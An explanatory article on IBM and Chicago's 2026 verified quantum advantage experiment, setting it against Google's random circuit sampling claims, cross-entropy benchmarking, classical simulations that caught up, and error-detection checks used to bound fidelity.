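# IBM's 2026 verified quantum advantage result and the shift from speed records to trust

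## What IBM announced, and the terms needed to judge it

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that an IBM quantum computer had completed a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary, or classical, computers. They also said they could put a lower limit on how faithfully the machine had carried it out. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a defined task that no classical computer can do with comparable resources. Researchers disagree about whether the result must also be verifiable, and much of the argument over the announcement stems from that disagreement.

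In its press release, IBM (2026) described a calculation that used 70 "logical qubits", 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. But according to the website Live in the Future, Gambetta told Barron's on the same day that "we're not claiming quantum advantage" and offered "trusted computation" as the more nuanced term. If he said so, it is hard to reconcile with the title of IBM's release, in which IBM and Chicago "Demonstrate Quantum Advantage".

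*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical account. According to a consultant's analysis, PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), the paper's challenge had been open to rivals since 9 July on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where people post and compare quantum and classical results for the same problems. The other two papers, from IBM's partners Qedma and Algorithmiq, deal with a rhythmically driven magnet and with the spread of information through a disordered quantum system. Neither offers the same kind of guarantee. The result is easy to misdate because trade outlets were still reporting it in August, including Davison's *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* (2026) on the 3rd.

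Classical computers caught up quickly. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the ideal probability of every output IBM had published (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). The same month, the IBM and Chicago team replaced the announced circuit, whose qubits lay on an open line, with one whose qubits form a closed ring. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues used eight graphics processors to produce outputs for the ring circuit in about the time the quantum computer had needed (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Within a week of that result's entry on the tracker, the IBM and Chicago team posted a third circuit, which is beyond the methods Qiu and colleagues used.

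### Qubits, circuits and samples

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, its quantum counterpart, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of getting its corresponding value, 0 or 1, when someone measures the qubit. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and *n* qubits need 2ⁿ. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel each other.

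A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes, usually by acting on one or two qubits at a time, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. Take two qubits that both start at 0. A Hadamard gate on the first spreads its amplitude equally over 0 and 1. A controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit wherever the first is 1. The pair now has equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 and none on 01 or 10. This circuit has a depth of two, depth being the number of layers of gates that must run one after another. (Gates on different qubits can share a layer.)

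Measurement ends the run, turning each qubit into a 0 or 1 and destroying the amplitudes. One run of the small circuit therefore yields a single string, called a sample, which is equally likely to be 00 or 11. Learning more about the state requires preparing and measuring it again.

The line circuit, which IBM announced in July, has the same ingredients in larger numbers. Its 70 qubits sit in a row and pass through 70 layers of two-qubit gates. The layers alternate between joining 34 and 35 neighbouring pairs, for a total of 2,415 gates. IBM counts only these layers in the circuit's depth, although random one-qubit gates sit between them. Each run gives a string of 70 bits, and the task is to produce strings with the frequencies set by the circuit. The team collected 2,051 usable strings in 16.1 minutes. The strings have no practical use. The task is a structured relative of random circuit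 sampling, in which a machine runs a randomly chosen circuit many times and records the outputs. Random circuit sampling has for years been the standard test for comparing quantum and classical machines.

### Fidelity and noise

Fidelity measures how closely the state a machine produced matches the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For an ideal state ψ and an actual state ρ, the formula is F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩. For example, a faulty machine might prepare either 00 or 11 at random instead of the two-qubit state above. Half its samples would be 00 and half 11, exactly as expected, but its fidelity would be only ½ because the fixed relation between the two amplitudes is missing. A different kind of measurement would expose the fault. A machine that emits pure noise scores ¼ on two qubits and 2⁻⁷⁰, effectively zero, on 70 qubits.

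That last figure helps in interpreting the guarantee. For the line circuit, Martiel and colleagues derived a lower bound of 0.284 on the fidelity, at 95% confidence, so the true value may be higher. A fidelity of 0.284 is far above noise, though it would be poor for most uses of a computer. PostQuantum warns against concluding that errors slipped through in the other 72% of runs, because fidelity measures the overlap between two states, not the success rate of individual runs.

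Noise lowers fidelity. Kechedzhi and Morvan (2024), in *Validating random circuit sampling as a benchmark for measuring quantum progress*, describe it as errors that accumulate over time and so limit how many qubits a processor can handle. In their simulations of the experiment, Martiel and colleagues assume an error rate of 0.1% for each two-qubit gate. If errors strike independently, the chance that all 2,415 gates work is 0.999 raised to the power 2,415, or about 9%. Qubits also decay while idle, and the machine sometimes misreads them at the end. For a version of the circuit without T gates, the team measured a fidelity of 0.32 after discarding the runs in which it had detected an error. It reports that this was 29 times the fidelity of the unprotected circuit, which implies that the unprotected circuit's fidelity was near 0.01.

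In most discussions of quantum computing, a logical qubit is one whose information is spread over several physical qubits so that the machine can find and repair errors during the computation. IBM's experiment detected errors but did not repair them. It used 27 extra qubits to check the 70 that held the data, and the team discarded every run in which a check detected an error, a procedure known as post-selection. It took about 3.5 million runs to produce the 2,051 samples, by PostQuantum's count. "Error-detected" would be a more exact term than "logical" for these qubits, and the press release's use of "error correction" somewhat overstates what the experiment did.

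### Easy gates, hard gates and classical simulation

The most direct way to simulate a circuit on a classical computer is to store all the amplitudes and update them gate by gate. This is easy for two qubits, but 70 qubits have 2⁷⁰ amplitudes, which would fill about nine billion terabytes at eight bytes each. No computer has that much memory, so a practical simulation has to exploit some feature of the circuit that makes storing every amplitude unnecessary.

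Circuits built only from Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates, are easy for a classical computer to simulate at any realistic size. In the two-qubit example, two statements fully determine the final state: the bits agree when read directly, and they also agree when a Hadamard gate is applied to each qubit before reading. A Clifford gate changes each such statement into another of the same type. A 70-qubit Clifford state can therefore be described by 70 statements of 141 bits each, or roughly 10,000 bits instead of the nine billion terabytes.

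A T gate breaks this bookkeeping. It leaves the amplitude of 0 alone and rotates the amplitude of 1 by an eighth of a turn in the complex plane, which can turn one of the statements into a sum of two. The next T gate can split the sum again, so ten T gates may leave 1,024 terms to track. With 468, in the worst case, the number of terms has 141 digits. The number grows far more slowly with better methods, but Martiel and colleagues cite a conjecture that approximate simulation by this route needs at least on the order of 2 to the power 0.228*t* terms for *t* T gates, or about 10³² for 468. They put the practical limit of current exact simulators of this type at around 75 T gates.

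IBM and Chicago named their task doped Clifford sampling, after the T gates that they inserted, like impurities, into a random Clifford circuit. The Clifford gates keep the circuit checkable, and the T gates are meant to make it hard to simulate. But the number of T gates is a poor guide to the difficulty. A different classical technique, tensor network contraction, writes the circuit as a web of small arrays and multiplies them together in a well-chosen order. The amount of computation depends on the shape of the web, and for the line circuit Manabe and colleagues found a contraction that takes the same amount regardless of the number of T gates.

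"Simulating" the circuit can also mean different things. A classical computer may calculate the probability that the ideal circuit produces a given string, or it may generate new strings with the right frequencies, which was the quantum computer's task. Manabe and colleagues point out that generating one sample generally takes several probability calculations, so calculating probabilities does not by itself match what the quantum computer did. Their August result consists of probabilities for IBM's strings, whereas Qiu and colleagues generated new strings for the ring circuit. In either case, a classical simulation has to match only the imperfect fidelity that the hardware reached.

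Any claim that a circuit is "classically intractable" therefore applies only to the methods people have tried. Martiel and colleagues wrote that they expected the simulation time for their circuit to change as methods and hardware improved.

### The verification problem

Some hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be hopeless for a classical computer, but if a quantum computer supplied them, anyone could check them by multiplying. Sampling has no such test. One could check the two-qubit circuit by running it a thousand times and comparing how often each string appears with the prediction. The line circuit has 2⁷⁰ possible outputs and IBM collected about two thousand samples, so in practice the list looks like coin flips, with no string appearing twice and no frequencies to compare.

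Good samples differ from coin flips by slightly favoring the strings to which the ideal circuit gives high probability. Detecting that preference requires knowing those probabilities, which a classical computer supposedly cannot calculate, so it could not check the output this way either. A wrong result is a real possibility because noise builds up quickly. In Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, the IBM physicist Abhinav Kandala asked of any machine that has surpassed its classical rivals, "how do you know you had the right result?"

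IBM's release, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, defines quantum advantage by two conditions. The computation must be beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods, and there must be reason to trust that its results are accurate. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025), used a similar standard to argue that several experiments claiming advantage had not yet achieved it.

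The hardness condition refers to "leading classical simulation methods", which are only the ones people know about. A computation can be beyond all of them on the day of an announcement and within reach a month later. Gambetta's phrase in the same release, "beyond the practical reach of classical computers", is stronger. The trust condition is different because a new classical algorithm can overturn a claim of hardness without changing whether the quantum run was faithful. The algorithm also finally lets outsiders check the run. This is roughly what happened with IBM, whose guarantee agreed with the classical calculations that ended its claim to hardness.

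People who work on these experiments have drawn different lessons from the verification problem. Google's demonstrations emphasize speed. The quantum processor finishes in minutes what would take the best known classical method years, and the evidence that it ran correctly comes largely from simpler circuits that a classical computer can still handle. IBM and Chicago want a fidelity bound for the hard circuit itself, obtained without simulating it. Others prefer tasks that end in a reproducible number, because a second quantum computer can repeat the measurement and compare results, whereas random samples can't be compared string by string. Qedma did this for part of its driven-magnet experiment, using a Quantinuum machine.

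The strictest standard is that an ordinary computer should be able to check the answer. Bill Fefferman, in *On the power of random quantum circuits*, a talk that predates the IBM experiment, described the ideal as a problem whose solution a classical computer can verify efficiently "with minimal trust in the experiment". Fefferman is also one of the IBM paper's Chicago authors, and the paper does not meet that standard or claim to. The schemes known to allow such a check need about as many qubits and operations as factoring does, according to Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?*. The random circuits that present machines can run do not allow it.

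## Google's speed demonstrations and why their hardest outputs could not be checked

Before its Quantum Echoes experiment, which measures a number that a second machine can reproduce, Google based its claims to quantum advantage on random circuit sampling. This task is good evidence partly because its rules are precise. The machine must run a published list of gates and return strings with the frequencies that quantum mechanics predicts. Because the gates are random, the circuit has no obvious pattern for a classical algorithm to exploit. The task also tests the hardware thoroughly. Google's 2019 announcement, *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, explains that the team chose a benchmark that a single substandard component would spoil.

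Theory also supports the claim that the task is hard. Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer a Century*, dates the contest between quantum and classical machines to 2018, when researchers at Berkeley, including Fefferman, published strong evidence of its difficulty. They showed that calculating the exact output probabilities of a typical random circuit is about as hard as calculating them for the hardest circuits, so a classical algorithm can't rely on most random circuits being easy. But real machines make errors and produce only samples, and extending the proof to noisy sampling requires unproven conjectures. LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, notes that many advantage experiments lack a rigorous proof of hardness.

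The most persuasive part of the case is how quickly the gap between quantum and classical running times grows with circuit depth. Sampling experiments count depth in cycles, each a layer of random one-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) estimates that a classical computer with a million processor cores would need two hours to imitate Google's 53-qubit machine at 12 cycles, two weeks at 14, four years at 16, 175 years at 18 and 10,000 years at 20. The quantum computer only has to run eight more cycles to go from 12 to 20. If an estimate is a thousand times too high, about four extra cycles make up the difference. Noise limits how many cycles can be added, because each one lowers the fidelity.

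### The 2019 experiment and its 10,000 years

Google ran the 20-cycle circuit on a processor called Sycamore. Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019) reported that Sycamore sampled one circuit a million times in about 200 seconds, and that a leading supercomputer would need approximately 10,000 years for the same task. They called this "quantum supremacy". Most researchers now use "quantum advantage" to mean the same thing.

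Sycamore's fidelity on this circuit was only about 0.2%, and the 10,000 years is the estimated time for a simulation of the same fidelity. The simulation method behind the estimate cuts the grid of qubits into two halves, each small enough for an ordinary computer to handle. It rewrites each of the 35 two-qubit gates that cross the cut as a sum of two or four terms that act on the halves separately. A path is a choice of one term for every crossing gate, and adding up all the paths, about 7 × 10¹⁹, gives the exact answer. The paths contribute almost equally, so adding up 0.2% of them takes 0.2% of the work and gives a fidelity of about 0.2%.

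Nobody ran this simulation in full. According to the supplement, the team split the work into about 10¹⁸ jobs, timed the first 1,000 at an average of 246 seconds each, and extrapolated. The full simulation would have cost $3.1 trillion at Google's own cloud prices. The 10,000-year figure was a careful estimate for one algorithm and did not rule out a faster one.

### Scoring samples with cross-entropy benchmarking

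To show that Sycamore's strings were more than noise, Google used linear cross-entropy benchmarking, or XEB. The method looks up the probability that the ideal circuit gives to each observed string, takes the average, multiplies it by 2ⁿ for *n* qubits and subtracts 1:

XEB = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The XEB calculation scores each string a machine returns by its ideal probability, so 00 scores 0.5 and 01 scores 0.3. A perfect machine returns the strings with exactly these probabilities, so its average score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and its XEB is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. Uniform guessing picks each string a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 0.25 and an XEB of 0. A machine that works perfectly in half its runs and guesses in the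 other half has an average of 0.3075 and an XEB of 0.23.

The half-working machine scores half as much as the perfect one, so dividing 0.23 by 0.46 recovers the share of good runs. The division is unnecessary for large random circuits because a perfect machine scores close to 1 on them. Their output probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas distribution. If *x* is a string's probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, so that the average *x* is 1, then *x* is distributed across all strings as e⁻ˣ. Most strings are less likely than average, and a few are several times likelier. A perfect machine draws each string in proportion to its probability, so the values of *x* among its samples are distributed as *x*e⁻ˣ, which has a mean of 2. Subtracting 1 gives a score of 1. About 37% of the strings have above-average probability, and a perfect machine draws about 74% of its samples from them.

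If errors turn the rest of the output into uniform noise, a machine with fidelity F has an XEB score of about F. Experimenters therefore use XEB to estimate fidelity, which they can't measure directly on so many qubits. XEB works even if no string appears twice, which matters when there are 2⁵³ possible strings. But low fidelities require many samples, because the statistical error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of samples. With a million samples the error is about 0.001, which is half of a score of 0.002.

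### How easier circuits stood in for the hardest ones

XEB has this verification problem because it requires the ideal probability of every observed string. Calculating those probabilities takes more work than imitating the quantum computer, since a classical imitation of Sycamore can skip 99.8% of the paths, while exact probabilities require all of them. Based on Google's 2019 figures, scoring the 20-cycle samples would therefore have taken about five million years. The team did calculate the full score for shallower circuits, up to 14 cycles on all 53 qubits, using an arrangement of gates that is easier to simulate.

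For the 20-cycle circuits, Google estimated the fidelity from simplified versions. In a "patch" circuit, the team removed every gate between two halves of the processor, scored each half separately and multiplied the two scores. An "elided" circuit is closer to the real one because it lacks only some of the earliest gates along the boundary. The halves still become entangled, but a classical computer can calculate the output, although this takes much more computation than for a patch circuit. As a third check, the team multiplied together the measured success rates of all the individual gates and readouts.

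The methods agreed where Google could compare them. On circuits of up to 38 qubits and 14 cycles, according to the supplement, patch scores were typically within 5% of the full score, and elided scores averaged 1.01 times the full score. Predictions from individual gates were within 10–20% of measured fidelities. Based on this agreement, the team ran ten elided circuits of 53 qubits and 20 cycles, collected three million samples from each, and estimated a fidelity of 0.224% ± 0.021 percentage points. This is about six standard errors above the 0.1% threshold Google had set for its claim.

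Applying that number to the unsimplified circuits requires some assumptions about noise. Multiplying success rates is correct only if errors occur independently, rather than clustering in time or in one part of the chip. XEB tracks fidelity only if an error leaves the output unrelated to the ideal pattern. The team tested this by scoring real samples against a reference circuit with one deliberate error added, and the score fell almost a hundredfold. The hardest assumption to test is that the machine performs as well on the full circuit as on the reduced one. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) that patch scores cannot detect errors in the gates removed to make the patches.

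Google's extrapolation seems to have been right. By 2022, classical methods had improved enough for another team to calculate the XEB of the hardest 2019 circuits. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (Morvan, Villalonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that the calculation confirmed Google's predictions. This is fairly strong evidence for the method, but it comes from the 2019 chip and was available only once classical computers could handle those circuits. So it doesn't settle the fidelity of the larger circuits Google has run since.

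### High scores without faithful sampling

A high XEB does not prove that a machine sampled correctly. In the two-qubit example, someone who answers 00 every time scores 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, more than double the perfect machine's 0.46. This happens because likely strings raise the score even when they don't appear with the right frequencies.

Finding likely strings with 53 qubits requires only a rough simulation. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) calculated approximate probabilities for three million groups of 1,024 strings and kept the three million strings that looked most likely. In theory, selecting the top one in 1,024 multiplies the XEB score by the natural logarithm of 1,024, or about 7. The team had to compute only 0.03% of the full tensor network to reach an XEB of 0.2%. It compared its amplitudes with exact ones and found that the simulation's fidelity was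 about 0.018%, lower than the computed share would suggest and about a tenth of the XEB.

Noise can also push XEB above fidelity without any cheating. If a processor has two halves that never interact, each with a fidelity of 0.1, the fidelity of the whole is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But its XEB is (1 + 0.1)² − 1 = 0.21, because a run in which one half fails still carries signal from the other. Google avoids this problem in its patch circuits by scoring each patch separately before multiplying. A classical computer can exploit the same effect by cutting a circuit in two and simulating the parts separately. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier group did this for the Sycamore circuit in 0.6 seconds, but its XEB of 0.0185% was only about a twelfth of Google's.

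In a real circuit, gates keep connecting the two halves, which erases the partial signal if the gates spread correlations faster than errors destroy them. Morvan and colleagues found a sharp boundary in the error rate, below which XEB settles at the fidelity. Above it, XEB stays higher than the fidelity, and a classical algorithm that treats the parts separately can compete. The team could not calculate the scores needed to map the boundary on 67 qubits, so it used 16-qubit experiments and simulations of up to 24 qubits, and took 0.47 errors per cycle across the whole processor as a conservative limit. Google's two later experiments were well below that limit. This answers the objection about splitting the circuit, but it assumes that results from small systems hold for large ones, and it gives less protection against methods like Zhao's that simulate a small part of the whole circuit.

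### How the 2019 gap closed

IBM disputed Google's 10,000-year estimate two days before Google's paper came out. According to LaRose, it could do so because a draft had leaked from a NASA server a month earlier. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) proposed storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes, about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, in the memory and on the disks of the Summit supercomputer. They estimated that the simulation would take about two and a half days. It would also output every amplitude at high fidelity, which is more than Sycamore produced.

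The proposal weakened the argument that each added cycle multiplies the classical computing time. A computer that holds the whole state needs only one more round of updates per cycle. Adding qubits still favors the quantum computer because each one doubles the storage a classical computer needs. But IBM never ran the calculation, and LaRose, writing five years later, calls the challenge "unsubstantiated". It is best read as showing that the 10,000-year estimate depended on the choice of algorithm.

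The simulations people actually ran used tensor networks. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, describe an earlier calculation that took 60 graphics processors (GPUs) five days and produced a million strings with an XEB of 0.739, hundreds of times Sycamore's score. These strings were correlated because the method fixed the values of some qubits and calculated many completions together, whereas each run of a quantum computer gives an independent string. Accounts differ on a later 304-second run on China's Sunway supercomputer. Zhao and colleagues report that it produced a million correlated samples, while *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor network methods, describes a single string from circuits defined differently from Google's. In either case, the run did not perform the same task as Sycamore.

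Pan and colleagues were the first to complete that task classically. They reduced the computation by removing four two-qubit gates from the circuit, which broke eight connections in the tensor network. Each break halved the fidelity, leaving it at 1/256. Smaller approximations lowered it to about 0.37%, still better than Sycamore's. A single pass through the network gave amplitudes for about a million randomly chosen groups of 64 strings, and the team drew one string from each group so that the samples would be independent. The work took 15 hours on 512 GPUs. In *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity*, Kalachev, Panteleev and colleagues (2021) used a different method that required a comparable amount of computation, equivalent to 15 months on one GPU.

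Fifteen hours is still 270 times as long as Sycamore's 200 seconds. But in June 2024 Zhao and colleagues used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million uncorrelated samples in 86.4 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore. Sycamore still used less energy, with 4.3 kilowatt-hours for its cooling water against 13.7 for the GPUs. LaRose counts the 2019 claim as refuted, a term he uses only when a classical simulation is faster than the quantum computer.

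However, Zhao's samples needed the selection trick to match Sycamore's XEB, and the simulation's fidelity was less than a tenth of Sycamore's. Pan's samples matched the fidelity but took far longer. A stricter test would require both fidelity and speed. Morvan and colleagues, most of them from Google, estimated in 2023 that the Frontier supercomputer could produce a million samples at Sycamore's fidelity in about six seconds. That estimate leaves very little of the original speed claim, even under the stricter test.

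### Which later claims still stand

Quantum machines have improved as well. The table shows how long Frontier would need to produce a million samples at the fidelity of each of the main sampling experiments. The 2023 estimates come from Morvan and colleagues, who looked for the method that needed the least computation. The 2026 estimates come from Sedrakyan and colleagues, who applied one simple method to every experiment and assumed unlimited memory. The Zuchongzhi processors belong to the University of Science and Technology of China. H2 and Helios are Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, in which any two qubits can interact.

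| Experiment | Qubits | Cycles | Fidelity | 2023 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore (2019) | 53 | 20 | 0.2% | 6 seconds | 14 days |
| Zuchongzhi 2.0 | 56 | 20 | 0.06% | 20 minutes | 45 days |
| Zuchongzhi 2.1 | 60 | 24 | 0.03% | 40 days | 1.6 years |
| Sycamore (2023) | 70 | 24 | 0.2% | 50 years | 1,500 years |
| Sycamore (2023) | 67 | 32 | 0.1% | 12 to 10,000 years | 1,500 years |
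| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 83 | 32 | 0.025% | – | 210 million years |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 20 | 17% | – | 70 years |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 26 | 4.5% | – | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |
| Nighthawk r2 | 61 | 36 | 0.23% | – | 110 years |

In 2024, LaRose listed Google's 67- and 70-qubit experiments as unrefuted and the two smaller Zuchongzhi runs as challenged, meaning that classical methods had made them much easier to simulate but had not beaten them. The 2026 estimates still put both Google experiments far beyond the reach of classical simulation, and Zuchongzhi 3.0 and Helios look even harder to refute. None of this is a proof, and an experiment can be unrefuted even if nobody has checked its output. For the 67-qubit circuit, Morvan and colleagues collected more than 70 million strings but could not calculate the XEB of the full circuit. They estimated the fidelity from gate errors and patches of the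 circuit, and tested the estimate by running circuits forwards and then backwards to see whether the qubits returned to their starting state.

The estimates of classical running time also depend heavily on assumptions about memory. For the 67-qubit circuit, Frontier would take about 10 trillion years if each GPU could use only its own memory. The estimate falls to 10,000 years if the whole machine can pool its memory (the paper's text says 60,000), and to 12 years if the disks count as memory too. The last two figures ignore the time needed to move data, so they understate the classical running time. Still, an estimate that varies by a factor of nearly a trillion is a poor basis for a precise claim of advantage.

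### The Nighthawk r2 experiment

Researchers have continued to make claims based on speed since IBM's July announcement. In September 2026, Sedrakyan and colleagues, most of them at the San Francisco company BlueQubit, reported a sampling experiment on Nighthawk r2, a 120-qubit IBM processor that customers can use over the cloud. They ran a circuit of 61 qubits and 36 cycles, with 918 two-qubit gates, and collected a million samples in 19 seconds. They estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 110 years. The team used IBM's standard software and no special calibration, which makes the experiment easier for others to repeat than Google's.

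The 110-year estimate comes from counting operations. Computing one amplitude takes about 10²² operations on complex numbers, each of which takes eight ordinary machine operations. Drawing a million samples by the usual method requires about ten million probabilities, but matching a fidelity of 0.23% instead of 100% reduces the work in proportion. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take Frontier about 110 years at 20% of its peak speed.

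Better methods could shorten the estimated simulation time. The same formula gives 14 days for the 2019 Sycamore circuit, whereas Morvan and colleagues got six seconds, largely by reusing intermediate results for many strings at once. Such savings are greatest for shallow circuits, so a similar reduction is unlikely at 36 cycles, but Sedrakyan and colleagues say the history of the benchmark suggests some method will reduce the computation needed. Their results also show that adding cycles eventually stops widening the gap between the quantum processor and Frontier. Frontier's estimated time rises from two years at 32 cycles to 110 years at 36, then falls to 100 years at 40, because the computation needed for each amplitude has almost stopped growing by then while the fidelity keeps falling. Beyond that depth, a wider gap requires more qubits or fewer errors.

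The team again estimated the fidelity from stand-in circuits. It cut the 61 qubits into three or four patches in several ways and multiplied the patch scores. It also ran "mirror" circuits, which apply a random circuit and then its exact inverse. A perfect machine would end where it started, so the share of runs that do so gives a fidelity without simulation. Errors in the second half can partly cancel those in the first and inflate the result, so the team added random gate changes to suppress this. The two methods agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles, and at 36 the measurements ranged from 0.18% to 0.22%, slightly below the fitted 0.23%. This is better evidence than patches alone, because the mirror circuits use the connections that any one set of patches leaves out. But both methods measure circuits related to the hard one, while the bound that IBM and Chicago announced in July was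 meant to apply to the hard circuit itself.

The team also tested cutting the circuit and simulating the parts separately. The best version it found reached only a tenth of the experiment's score. One version did match the score of the previous generation of the chip, which had lower fidelity, and the team had to argue that running it would take too much computation. Other ways of inflating XEB, such as Zhao's selection of likely strings, have not been ruled out. Calculating the amplitude of a single sample would occupy all of Frontier for about two days, so scoring all million samples would take more than 5,000 years. BlueQubit has published the strings, so anyone who finds a method that needs much less computation can score them.

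## IBM and Chicago's case: a hard circuit with a fidelity bound

Google and BlueQubit inferred the fidelity of their hardest circuits from easier ones with missing or different gates. IBM and Chicago also start from an easier circuit, but they can calculate a limit on how much the fidelity drops between it and the hard one. Their easier circuit contains only Clifford gates, so they can measure its fidelity at full size. Inserting T gates turns it into the hard circuit. Martiel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the T gates can lower the fidelity only slightly. They subtract the maximum loss from the measured value to get a lower bound on the hard circuit's fidelity.

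The current version of their paper applies the method to the ring circuit. Manabe, Gu and Pan, who had simulated the line circuit as outsiders, are now co-authors.

### The Clifford circuit and its checks

The ring circuit starts with 64 qubits at 0 and applies a Hadamard gate to each. It then applies 73 layers of controlled-Z gates, which reverse the sign of an amplitude wherever both of their qubits are 1. Each layer joins the qubits in 32 neighbouring pairs, and the next layer shifts the pairing by one qubit. The layers contain 2,336 controlled-Z gates in total. Between layers, every qubit goes through one of two Clifford operations, chosen at random.

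The checks rely on three operations called Pauli operators. X flips a qubit between 0 and 1, Z reverses the sign of its amplitude for 1, and Y does both. Clifford gates turn Pauli operators into other Pauli operators. For instance, an X before a Hadamard gate has the same effect as a Z after it. A classical computer can therefore easily trace an X or a Z through thousands of Clifford gates. It can also find sets of Pauli operators that cancel out when inserted at particular points in the circuit. Each set can serve as a check, because an error between those points can stop them from cancelling.

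Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025), in *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, showed how to detect errors with fewer extra gates. Older checks measured one operator across many qubits at a single moment. On a chip where qubits interact only with their neighbours, this takes many extra gates, each of which can introduce new errors. A spacetime code spreads the check over time. An extra qubit interacts with one neighbouring data qubit at several moments, and the circuit's own gates carry the effects of distant errors to that data qubit. In a simulation of a 26-qubit circuit, checks of this type kept about a thousand times as many runs as the older ones, and a smaller share of those runs were wrong.

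### One check on a tiny circuit

A small example circuit has two data qubits, A and B, and three gates: a controlled-Z between them, a √X on A (half of an X, so two in a row make a full flip), and another controlled-Z. If someone applies an X to A before the first gate, the first controlled-Z turns it into an X on A and a Z on B. The √X leaves both unchanged. The second controlled-Z adds another Z on B, which cancels the first, leaving only the X on A. Applying a second X to A at the end cancels that too, so the two X operators together have no effect, whatever state A and B started in.

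Turning this into a check requires an extra qubit, C, that controls both flips. C starts with equal amplitudes on 0 and 1. Two controlled-NOT gates flip A at the two chosen moments, but only in the part of the state where C is 1. If nothing goes wrong, the flips cancel, so A and B end up in the same state in both parts, and a final Hadamard gate returns C to 0.

Suppose an accidental X hits B between the two controlled-Z gates. In the part of the state where C is 1, B also carries a Z at that moment. Reversing the order of an X and a Z flips the sign, so this part of the state ends with the wrong sign. The Hadamard gate then takes C to 1 instead of 0. This reveals the error on B, even though C never interacts with B, and the experimenters discard the run.

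The check misses an accidental Z on B at the same moment. That error commutes with the Z already there, meaning their order makes no difference, so C still reads 0. On A, where the check acts as an X between the two controlled-Z gates, it detects an accidental Z but misses an accidental X. In general, a check detects an error only if the error does not commute with the check's operator at that place and time.

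### Choosing checks that are worth their cost

Nineteen unused qubits next to the ring on IBM's chip could each have hosted a check. For each one, a search program placed two Pauli operators at random moments on the neighbouring data qubit and added more until they all cancelled. This produced up to 9,000 candidate checks, which the program scored by how much simulated noise they left undetected. Checks at seven of the 19 positions detected nothing new and slightly lowered the fidelity, because the gates that connect a check to the circuit introduce errors of their own. The team kept the other 12 checks, which add 308 two-qubit gates, for a total of 2,644, and detect 93% of single errors.

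Chongder and Kumar (2026) built a game that shows the trade-off on a smaller scale. In *Spacetime Sentinels*, they simulated every legal move on six-qubit circuits and scored each by the fidelity and the share of runs that survived. With 6 layers of gates, adding checks lowered the score. With 18 layers, the best set of checks raised the fidelity from 0.629 to 0.886, and the score rose by about 10% despite the lost runs. Checks are therefore most useful on deep circuits, where there are many errors to remove.

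The ring experiment keeps a run only if all 12 checks read 0. It also drops runs in which a separate test, using additional neighbouring qubits, detects a type of error that persists. That test typically raises the fidelity by 10% and removes 15% of the runs. After both steps, 3.83 runs in 10,000 remain.

### Measuring the Clifford circuit's fidelity

The team measures the fidelity of the Clifford state by direct fidelity estimation, which tests statements that are true of the ideal state. For example, the two-qubit state with equal amplitudes on 00 and 11 satisfies four such statements. The first is that the bits agree, and the second is that they also agree after a Hadamard gate on each qubit. The third follows from combining those two, and the fourth is trivially true. Each statement corresponds to a Pauli operator called a stabilizer, which experimenters can measure. A run scores +1 if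 it satisfies the statement and −1 if it does not.

A perfect machine averages 1 on all four stabilizers. A faulty machine that prepares either 00 or 11 at random averages 1 on the first two and 0 on the other two, because its bits agree only half the time after the Hadamard gates. Its overall average is ½, which is also its fidelity. IBM's *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, a tutorial that shares its title with the 2025 paper, derives that the fidelity for every Clifford state is the average over all its stabilizers.

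A 64-qubit state has 2⁶⁴ stabilizers, but a random sample is enough to estimate the average. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. The team drew 80 stabilizers and ran the circuit 250,000 times for each, which left about 96 accepted runs per stabilizer. The 20 million runs took about an hour and a half and gave a fidelity of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.01.

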